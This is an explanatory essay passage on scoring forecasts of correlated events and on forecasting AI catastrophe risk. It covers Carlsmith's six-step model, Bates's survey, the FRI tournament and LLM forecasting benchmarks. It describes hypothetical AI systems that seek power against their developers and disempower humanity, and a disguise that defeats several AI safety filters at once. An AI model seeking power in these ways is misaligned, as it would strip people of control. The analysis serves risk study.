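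Ziegel and Gneiting tried this on eight simulated forecasters, each with 4,000 forecasts of two quantities. One forecaster had the correct marginals but made the dependence only 60% as strong as it was, and the new histogram was visibly uneven. The histogram was also uneven for forecasters with bad marginals, so it has to be read alongside the ordinary histograms for each quantity. In another simulation, with 50 quantities, the new method revealed errors in dependence that were hard to see in the 2008 histogram when each forecast had only eight simulated outcomes.

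A perfect forecast always passes this test, but so can a flawed one, because the method reduces each outcome to a single number and different mistakes can cancel out.

### Why dependence has no score of its own

A score for dependence alone could give credit to a forecaster who is good at seeing connections, even one with mediocre marginals. Ziel and Berk proposed scores of this kind, which evaluate only the copula. They also noticed that if the marginals are wrong, a bad forecast can get a better copula score than the true distribution.

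In *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?*, Fissler and Hoga (2024) proved that, unless the marginals are known and fixed, no copula score has its best expected value exactly when the forecaster reports the true copula.

Their proof uses mixtures. Suppose two quantities are independent on quiet days, when both are between 0 and 1, and independent on busy days, when both are between 2 and 3. Half of all days are busy. If a proper score for the copula existed, a forecast of independence would get the best expected score on each kind of day, and therefore over all days, because the overall expected score is the average of the two. But over all days the quantities are dependent, since whenever one is above 2, so is the other, and so the score can't be proper.

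This argument does not rule out scores for the whole joint distribution, because the best joint forecast for quiet days differs from the best one for busy days. It also does not apply when the marginals are fixed, because two distributions with the same marginals and the same copula are identical, so mixing them changes nothing.

Fissler and Hoga instead offer a two-step test. It first compares the two forecasters' marginal scores and stops if they differ significantly. Otherwise, it compares the copula scores, which for the log score are the dependence terms above. The thresholds keep the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%.

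Fissler and Hoga simulated pairs of forecasters who differed only in how well they forecast the dependence among five quantities. After 300 occasions, the second step of the test detected the difference 89% of the time. This fell to 50% when both forecasters were equally bad at forecasting the individual quantities, so poor individual forecasts make it harder to judge dependence even when neither forecaster's are better. Fissler and Hoga also applied the test to forecasts of daily returns on five stock indices in 2022. Two leading models did about equally well on the separate indices, but one was significantly better on the dependence between them. An ordinary log score of the joint forecasts also showed that the models differed, but not whether the difference was in the separate indices or the dependence between them.

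The theorem assumes continuous quantities, such as returns or temperatures. Yes-or-no events don't have a unique copula, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to most questions about AI risk. But the mixture argument also works for yes-or-no events. In the common-cause example, the correlation between the filter's and the monitor's failures is zero on disguised requests, zero on ordinary ones and 0.29 over all requests. So no proper score can exist for the correlation alone here either.

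In practice this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because nobody has to ask forecasters for a copula or a correlation. As with the three safeguards, people can ask whether A and B will both happen and score the answer as usual. The probabilities of A, of B, and of both together determine the full joint distribution of the two events. A forecaster might still do better on the combined question only because their separate probabilities for A and B were better, so it helps to compare scores on the separate questions first, as in the two-step test.

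### How many questions a record is worth

After the 2020 election, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, checked how many states had fallen within their 95% intervals. The coverage wasn't too bad, but they attributed that to luck. A slightly better result for Joe Biden would have put all 50 states inside the intervals, and a slightly worse one would have put many outside. Forecast errors are correlated across states, so the 50 results amount to far fewer than 50 independent tests.

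A short calculation shows how far. Suppose a forecaster's scores on *n* questions each have variance σ², and every pair of scores has correlation *r*. The variance of the average score is the sum of *n* variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big).$$

With *m* independent questions the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

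$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

This is the same formula used for averaging forecasters with correlated errors, applied to questions instead. Fifty questions whose scores correlate at 0.3 give about as much information as three independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because *m*, the effective number of independent questions, cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 3.3 here.

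Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 50 events a 10% chance. The expected Brier score is 0.09. Someone who assumes the events are independent will calculate a standard error of 0.034 for the average score, but if each pair of events has a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.135. An average score of 0.2 would then look like strong evidence of bad forecasting to anyone who ignored the correlation, but it would be unremarkable. When comparing two forecasters on the same questions, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores on each question, which may be higher or lower than the correlation between the events.

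Scoring forecasts from separate occasions helps more than adding questions about the same one. Four elections with 50 states each would provide about as much information as 13 independent questions, if each election's polling error were unrelated to the last. That condition is doubtful. Scientific American reports that state polls underestimated Trump again in 2020, by a median of 2.6 points in states where they had favored Biden and 6.4 points in Republican states.

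### Records in which the common cause never appears

None of these methods can help if the common cause never appears in the data. The mortgage data from before the crash, for example, included no national fall in house prices. In the safeguards example, if nobody used the disguise while the developers were collecting data, each of the three safeguards would appear to fail on 6.3% of harmful requests instead of 10%, and the failures would look independent. A forecaster who had been saying 10% would seem overcautious, and the standard advice would be to recalibrate to 6.3%.

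| | Forecast of 10% | Recalibrated forecast of 6.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score while the disguise is absent | 0.0605 | 0.0592 |
| Expected Brier score over all requests | 0.0900 | 0.0914 |
| Chance of triple failure if multiplied | 0.1% | 0.025% |

Recalibrating improves the score over the period of the record but worsens it in the long run. It harms the joint forecast much more. Multiplying the original figures understates the probability of triple failure by a factor of 26, and multiplying the recalibrated figures understates it by a factor of about 100. On the log score, the recalibrated forecaster gains a little on each ordinary request and loses about 42 times as much on each disguised one. Anyone who ranked the two forecasters before disguised requests appeared would probably choose the recalibrated one, which does worse in the long run.

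If each request had an independent 5% chance of using the disguise, a record of a hundred requests would miss it less than 1% of the time. But a new method of attack tends to spread once somebody finds it. If the disguise were instead in use for one whole year in twenty, a five-year record would miss it 77% of the time, even if it contained millions of requests. Rejecting that one-in-twenty rate at the usual 5% level would take 59 years without the disguise.

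Election forecasters were in a similar position before 2016. Quanta Magazine (2016) attributes the accurate predictions that both Silver and Wang made in 2012 to polling errors that were independent and averaged out. Making little allowance for a shared error did not hurt a forecast that year. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) examines a model of the 2016 race that gave Clinton more than an 80% chance of winning, and shows that this confidence depended heavily on assuming that the shared polling error was centered on zero. More polls could not have tested that assumption, because an error common to all of them looks exactly like a real change in support. The evidence against it came from earlier elections, where polls had often missed in one direction.

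## Forecasting AI risk one question at a time, 2021 to 2026

Unlike election forecasters, people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to learn from. They have therefore split the catastrophe into steps and judged each one, or asked about smaller events that will come sooner, such as an AI system reaching a certain test score. Both approaches produce separate probabilities, so they can go wrong if people misjudge how the steps or events depend on one another.

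### Six steps to disaster

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains the best-known chain of steps. Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, first released the report in April 2021. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. He calls a system "aligned" if it would not seek power in ways its developers did not intend.

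| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
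| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He suggested adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the six steps. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He justifiably asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he used low and high estimates for the same steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

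Multiplying the steps is valid because of the chain rule of probability. For any events *A*, *B* and *C*,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B),$$

where the bar means "given that". The rule does not assume that the events are independent, because any dependence between them goes into the conditional probabilities. The danger is that people answer each question without taking in what the earlier steps would have taught them.

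The answers can change a lot, as in the example of three AI safeguards whose failures share a common cause. The first safeguard fails on 10% of harmful requests. The second fails 36% of the time when the first has failed, and the third fails 72% of the time when both have failed. Multiplying these rates gives the correct probability that all three fail, 2.6%. The rates rise because each failure makes it more likely that the request uses the disguise. That probability starts at 5% and rises to 40% after one failure and 89% after two.

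Carlsmith did try to condition his answers. He expected weaker systems to misbehave first and alert people to the problem, so a trillion dollars of damage would mean the world had not responded adequately to those warnings. He wrote that things would look dire by then, and put the chance of permanently losing control at 40%. But he listed the difficulty of updating on imagined events as a reason to distrust estimates like his.

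### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, recommends against this style of reasoning altogether in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four, the same numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

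Yudkowsky thinks people update too little when they imagine a surprise, compared with how much they update when it happens. He thinks they also overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. Avoiding extreme probabilities distorts a forecast more when it multiplies more steps together. If each of six steps really has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the outcome has a 53% chance. A cautious forecaster who says 75% for each step will get 18%.

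The defence of using many steps is that some outcomes require many things to happen. Carlsmith points out that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide those requirements. He also tried an argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak check, as he more or less admitted, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

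Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he wanted to see more examples before calling the method a fallacy. His request was fair, because Silver's forecast is a single case that Yudkowsky picked after it had gone badly. A proper test would include step-by-step forecasts that correctly gave low probabilities to things that never happened.

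*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people can make the opposite mistake by listing alternative routes to an outcome. If there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is just under 10%. Someone reluctant to go below 5% for any route will get about 40%. The same habit of avoiding extreme numbers tends to make a risk look small when people list many steps it requires and large when they list many routes to it.

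### Linked difficulties can help or hurt

Links between the steps can make the total risk lower than a naive product, as well as higher. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that weakness in one area can offset strength in another. In a simple example, humanity is either competent or incompetent at AI, with equal probability. Disaster requires people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work humans can, and to be unable to align it. Competent people have a 90% chance of building it and a 20% chance of being unable to align it, while incompetent people have chances of 30% and 80%.

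Overall, the chance of building AGI is 60% and the chance of being unable to align it is 50%. Multiplying gives 30%, but the true chance of disaster is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 21\%.$$

The people most likely to fail at alignment often fail to build anything dangerous in the first place.

The reply is that other difficulties push the risk up. Suppose instead that disaster requires people to be unable to align AGI and also unable to agree not to build it. If competent people have a 20% chance of each failure, incompetent people have an 80% chance, and people are equally likely to be either, then each failure has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying those overall chances gives 25%, but the true chance of both failures is 34%. So a forecaster who knows that competence affects several steps also has to work out whether it makes each one more or less likely.

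### Mixing forty-two people's answers

Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions resembled Carlsmith's, but assumed that somebody invents AGI, had no 2070 deadline and excluded catastrophes that people cause deliberately. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers, so a single simulation might combine one respondent's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could regain control.

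More than half the simulations gave a risk below 3%. Bates argued that forecasters had overlooked this because one low answer makes the whole product low, even if the other answers are high. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the simulated odds.

Readers objected that one person's answers to different steps tend to be correlated. The author replied by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the products with those from answers mixed across respondents.

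| How the results were averaged | Answers mixed between people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Mixing cut the ordinary mean by almost half. If respondents' answers to different steps were unrelated, mixing should have left the mean unchanged, apart from the effects of chance and some missing answers. Evidently, people who gave high answers to some steps tended to give high answers to others, and mixing broke up that pattern.

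As an extreme example, suppose one person gives a 10% probability to each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the answer for each step can come from either person, there are 64 possible combinations, only two of which are views that either person holds, and the average falls to 2.6%.

The geometric mean hides most of the effect of links between the answers. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related, so a geometric mean of the probabilities would be the same whether or not the answers were linked. A geometric mean of odds behaves almost the same way when the probabilities are small, so the modest gap between 1.6% and 2.3% is no evidence that the links are weak.

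These figures measure dependence between people's answers, and don't directly show that the steps themselves are dependent. Whether mixing different people's answers helps or hurts depends on why the answers cluster. If the 42 respondents hold rival views of the world and one of those views is roughly right, mixing destroys useful information, because nobody knows which view is right and that shared uncertainty links all the steps. If the answers cluster only because some people are gloomy by temperament, mixing could remove a bias. But each respondent was supposed to condition later answers on earlier ones. Bob's answer about regaining control depends on how he imagines alignment going wrong, so it may make little sense after Alice's answer.

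The essay's author conceded that dependence was its biggest limitation, but found that most of the correlations involved the alignment step. He or she thought that an error of about half would not be a "showstopper" when opinions differed by factors of ten or more. That reasonably defends the point that opinions vary enormously, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as an estimate of the risk.

Other critics objected to the choice of average. In about 7.6% of the simulations the risk was above 35%. Those simulations alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, which therefore can't be 1.6%. Someone who thinks each simulation is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary mean when deciding how to bet.

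The survey also provides a small test of the multiple-stage fallacy, because respondents estimated the total risk directly as well as step by step. Bates reports a pooled direct estimate of 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the pooled estimates for each step. Among the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The direct estimates were higher, as Yudkowsky would predict, but not by much. However, respondents gave both sets of answers in one sitting, so some may have made them match.

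### A tournament about catastrophe

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to FRI (2025), 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) took part. They answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, describes a four-stage process in which participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

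| Median forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 the organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. This method gives people a reason to think hard, but it can't expose an error that the whole group shares. The participants who best predicted others' answers also gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar notes that superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whose views they may simply have known well.

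The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of the risks from biological threats and nuclear weapons. As in Bates's survey, this is a correlation between people's answers, and it doesn't show whether they thought an AI disaster would make nuclear war more likely.

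In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived, a question the tournament had not included. The superforecasters who answered had earlier put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their median for human extinction rose to 1%. For the AI experts, the figure rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar cautions that the two surveys defined extinction slightly differently. Still, both groups clearly thought much of the later risk depended on AGI arriving.

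### Four surprises in the same direction

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the results AI systems achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

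| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| All four, if independent | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All four, at most | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A superforecaster who thought that rapid progress would bring all four results together was surprised only by the rapid progress, and so was much less wrong about the combination than one who thought the results were independent. If the speed of AI progress linked the results the way the economy links borrowers in Vasicek's model of loan losses, with a correlation of 0.5, the superforecasters' separate figures would imply a joint probability of about 0.4%, over a hundred times higher than if the results were independent.

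One shared misjudgment about the speed of AI progress probably explains most of these misses. All four were in the same direction, and improvements in language models help on many tests at once. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters gave a median forecast of $4.50 per kilogram for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024, and experts gave $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air that year than the 0.01 million tonnes captured.

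The group figures don't show whether the same people missed all four results or different people were badly wrong about each. Two of the four results also concern mathematics, so they would be linked even if progress in other fields had been slow.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The medians of participants' forecasts were more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, but they were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

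FRI also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This doesn't show that a better understanding of AI progress has no bearing on the risk, because many of the questions covered quite different subjects, such as hydrogen and bioweapons, and if one driver moved the AI results together, there were effectively fewer AI questions than the number asked.

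The same driver could affect several of Carlsmith's steps. Faster progress makes powerful systems by 2070 more likely. It also leaves less time to learn from early warnings, which he calls a worrying feature of rapid progress. If a forecaster starts with his figures and raises only the first from 65% to 95%, the overall probability rises from 5.1% to 7.5%. If faster progress also raises the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth steps by ten percentage points each, the overall probability becomes 13.5%. These increases are invented, but they show how a forecaster who corrects one question at a time can miss most of the effect of a single surprise.

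### Wrong about the links or wrong about the driver

Several misses in the same direction can come from two different mistakes. A forecaster may give each event the right probability but fail to see that the events are linked, or may understand the links but misjudge the common factor that drives the events.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast. Each of four test results has a 90% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, and nothing else links them. Anna gets each result's overall probability right but treats the results as independent. Ben understands how progress links them but thinks the chance of fast progress is only 5%.

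| | Correct | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result | 22% | 22% | 9% |
| A second result, once one has happened | 75% | 22% | 46% |
| All four results | 13% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Brier score per question if all four happen | | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log score for the combination if all four happen | | 6.1 | 3.4 |

If all four results happen, Anna gets the better Brier score on the separate questions, so anyone who looked only at those scores would prefer her forecast. Ben gets the better log score on the combination. His forecast would be more useful for a safety decision that depends on several things happening together, although he also badly underestimates the risk.

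Test results from many periods or many technologies would do much more to separate the two mistakes than further results from the same few years. Anna's separate forecasts would prove calibrated in the long run, with her misses arriving in clusters, while Ben's would stay too low. A quicker way is to ask each of them how likely a second result is once the first has happened. Questions of this type can also improve risk assessments. Recording whether people change their other forecasts after a surprise would help too, because Ben would raise his at once and Anna would see no reason to.

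On 10 November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which could collect such records. It planned to question 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy roughly every month. If it repeats its questions, researchers could check whether an unexpected result on one test changes the same person's forecasts about other tests, jobs or accidents. They would need each expert's individual forecasts, because averages for the whole panel could hide whether the same people were revising several forecasts together.

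Short-term questions can also help settle disagreements about long-term risk, but only if their answers are linked to that risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. A question on which both groups expect the same answer does little to show which group is right.

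The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others concern US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. AGI could change all of these, so the 2030 results may again include several surprises with a single cause.

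## Language models as forecasters of joint events, 2024 to 2026

Few people will fill in a joint forecast for more than a handful of events. Researchers can ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about far more combinations. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that gave models 1,000 questions every two weeks. Half were single yes-or-no questions and half were pairs of them. For each pair, a model had to give the probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would.

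### How models did on pairs

The researchers left pairs of events out of the 200 questions they gave to people because expert forecasters are expensive. To compare people with models on pairs, they multiplied people's separate forecasts, as if the two events were independent. This can put people at a disadvantage only when the events are linked.

People still did better, especially when pairs were included. On single questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. With pairs included, the scores were 0.076 for superforecasters, 0.096 for the public and 0.130 for the best model, GPT-4o. Uninformed guesses also score better on pairs, where giving each of the four combinations 25% scores 0.188, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% on a single question.

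Those averages combine pairs and single questions, but separate averages can be calculated by subtraction. The table gives them for the questions that came from datasets, such as share prices and counts of protests.

| Forecaster | Single questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (multiplied for pairs) | 0.118 | 0.082 |
| General public (multiplied for pairs) | 0.153 | 0.108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.159 |
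| GPT-4o | 0.161 | 0.179 |
| Someone who knows nothing | 0.25 | 0.188 |

On single questions, Claude scored between the two human groups. If it had multiplied its separate forecasts, it would probably have scored about 0.1 on pairs, as the human groups did, but it scored 0.159 by forecasting the pairs directly. The 0.1 figure is only an estimate, since the pairs may have included questions that Claude found unusually hard. The gap was smaller on questions from prediction markets, but the models had seen a human crowd's forecasts for those questions, and the researchers scored unresolved ones against that same crowd.

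These results don't show that the models misjudged how events depend on each other. Both questions in a pair came from the same source, but they may have had little to do with each other, as with two questions about protests in different countries. Ignoring dependence also worsens the Brier score only slightly. If two events each have a 50% chance and their correlation is 0.3, the expected score is 0.188 for a forecaster who treats them as independent and 0.182 for one who gets the dependence right. The models' scores worsened by far more than that difference, so they were probably just bad at producing four related probabilities. These were also 2024 models, and later ones may do better.

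Later editions of the benchmark are unlikely to settle that. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, announced a redesign in autumn 2025 with 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions in each round. The original had the same numbers of single questions, according to a presentation by ForecastBench (2025), so the redesign evidently dropped the pairs. The announcement doesn't mention them or explain the change. A plausible reason is that the benchmark exists to compare models with people, and no people had ever answered the pairs.

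Models meanwhile kept improving on single questions. In the redesigned benchmark GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. Superforecasters still led the main leaderboard in April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. It also points out that the human answers date from mid-2024 and concern different questions from the ones models now get.)

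### Contradictions that show before the outcome

Some errors in related forecasts can be detected before the outcomes are known. Suppose one part of an AI system gives the Republican a 60% chance of winning an election and another part gives the Democrat 60%, and one of them must win. A trader could sell, for 60 cents each, two contracts that pay $1 if the named candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts allow no Dutch book exactly when at least one probability distribution fits them all. Such forecasts are called coherent.

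Removing a contradiction can also improve accuracy. If the system changes both forecasts to 50%, its average Brier score goes from 0.26 to 0.25 whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues built checks for language models on this idea, testing whether forecasts obeyed selected logical rules. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee from a whole set of forecasts:

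$$\ell = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event *i*, and $b_i$ is the trader's stake on it, negative for a bet against. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The trader picks the stakes that maximize profit in the worst outcome. ℓ is also the smallest distance the forecasts have to move to become coherent, where distance is the largest change in any single forecast.

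In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a share price would fall slightly and a 38.33% chance that it would rise slightly, but an 81.67% chance that it would do one or the other. The two separate chances add up to only 78.33%. Suppose a trader can buy and sell contracts at the model's odds, each paying a third of a dollar if its event happens. Buying the contracts on a slight fall and a slight rise, and selling the one that covers both, makes about 1.1 cents whatever the price does.

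Andrews and Sarkar put 14 overlapping questions to 15 models, for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so models with similar accuracy can differ about a hundredfold in coherence. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate.

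Adding 16 questions about how two stocks would move together raised the guaranteed profit available against GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by a further 0.24 cents. Some increase was to be expected, because adding questions can never lower this measure. But a separate comparison with a fixed number of questions also found that forecasts were less coherent when the events had richer logical links. Showing the model a relevant news headline made its forecasts less coherent too.

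### Repairing the contradictions

The obvious repair is to move the forecasts to the nearest coherent set, but this ignores why they disagreed. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, made use of the reasons. Their method starts by having one language model write variants of a question, of three kinds:

- The complement, such as "Will the candidate fail to win?"
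- Alternatives that together cover every possibility, exactly one of which must happen.
- A nested chain, such as winning by at least 1% and winning by at least 5%.

A forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 then researches and answers each variant separately. Finally, a smaller model reads all the answers and their reasoning together and revises each probability. Yuan and colleagues trained this smaller model to score well on the original questions, satisfy the logical rules, and stay close to the first forecasts.

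The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Violations of the three kinds of rule fell by between 82% and 90%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nested rules |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs of the original system | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
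| Untrained model asked to reconcile the answers | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two rows show that a system can remove every contradiction and still gain little accuracy, or even lose some. Without the written reasoning, Yuan and colleagues' method improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the smaller model more evidence to read, and much less from the logic.

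### What the logical rules leave open

Coherence checks don't measure how likely two different events are to happen together. In the three-safeguard example, forecasts of 0.1%, 2.6% and 10% for triple failure would all pass, because they all lie within the Fréchet bounds. A forecaster who always multiplies the individual probabilities of logically unrelated events will pass every coherence check, however strongly the events depend on each other.

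Yuan and colleagues' method doesn't address this problem, because each of its groups contains variants of a single question. It makes forecasts of an election more consistent with one another, but doesn't capture how the election affects the stock market. Yuan and colleagues suggest "soft" constraints between related events as future work, which would be closer to what joint forecasts need.

Coherence checks could still be useful if people asked a model about the link between two events in several ways. Suppose a model assigns A and B a 10% chance each, and B a 50% chance if A happens. The chance of both must then be 5%. If the model's direct estimate of that chance is 1%, it contradicts the 50% estimate, and nobody should rely on either. If the direct estimate is 5%, the two are at least consistent, though they may be wrong.

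### Coherent parts that make an incoherent whole

Companies increasingly build AI systems in which one model divides up a task and passes the pieces to others. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studied how this affects forecasts. In one example, four specialist models each estimated the probability that a particular sector would produce the largest stock market launch by an American AI startup in 2026. The sectors were infrastructure, model developers, applications, and anything else. No single answer contradicted itself, but because exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, the probabilities should have added up to 1 rather than the 2.50 they did.

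A program can make the four specialists' forecasts add up to 1 by subtracting about 0.375 from each. But this treats all four as equally overconfident, and there is no particular reason to think they were.

Kotawala proved that separately coherent sets of forecasts are guaranteed to be coherent when combined only if no logical rule connects questions in different sets. To measure how often contradictions arise in practice, Kotawala corrected each of four models' forecasts to be coherent, then took groups of logically related questions and randomly assigned each question to one of the models. Some incoherence appeared in 94% of groups where exactly one event had to happen, but in only 33% of groups of the form "A, B, and both A and B". The second figure is lower because a range of answers for "both A and B" is logically possible, which gave the models more room to disagree without contradicting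 each other, and not because their judgment was better.

On groups of events where one had to happen, a panel of more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reduced the average error by 39%, but its forecasts were still incoherent 98% of the time. Giving the specialists the rule and one another's forecasts reduced the error in 16 of 20 cases but never eliminated it. A capable planning model that could query the specialists again eliminated it in all 200 trials, but required nearly seven times as many calls. Most of these tests simulated a divided system by assigning questions at random, so the rates for commercial products may be quite different.

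The theorem also implies that if no logical rule connects the parts, their forecasts can't contradict one another, even when they rest on incompatible assumptions. One specialist might forecast mortgage defaults assuming that house prices will rise, while another forecasts bank failures assuming that they will fall. The two forecasts would pass every coherence check. Only somebody who asked both specialists what they had assumed would find the problem. The rating agencies needed much the same check between their mortgage and CDO groups.

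### Whether AI forecasters share their mistakes

Consulting several companies' models is less of a safeguard if they all make the same mistakes. Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The three pairs had correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. The models answered in 2025, after the events, so some of the outcomes may have been in their training data. Removing the 154 questions that all three got right with high confidence left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78.

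A correlation of 0.77 sounds damning, but Spiro's errors are forecasts minus outcomes, and the shared outcomes alone can produce an even higher number. Suppose two forecasters face events with a 50% chance, and each says 50% plus or minus some private noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their judgments have nothing in common. But the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and the noise only 0.01, so their errors have a correlation of

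$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.01} \approx 0.96.$$

The comparison with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people is therefore fair only if the human figures come from the same kind of yes-or-no questions, scored the same way. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

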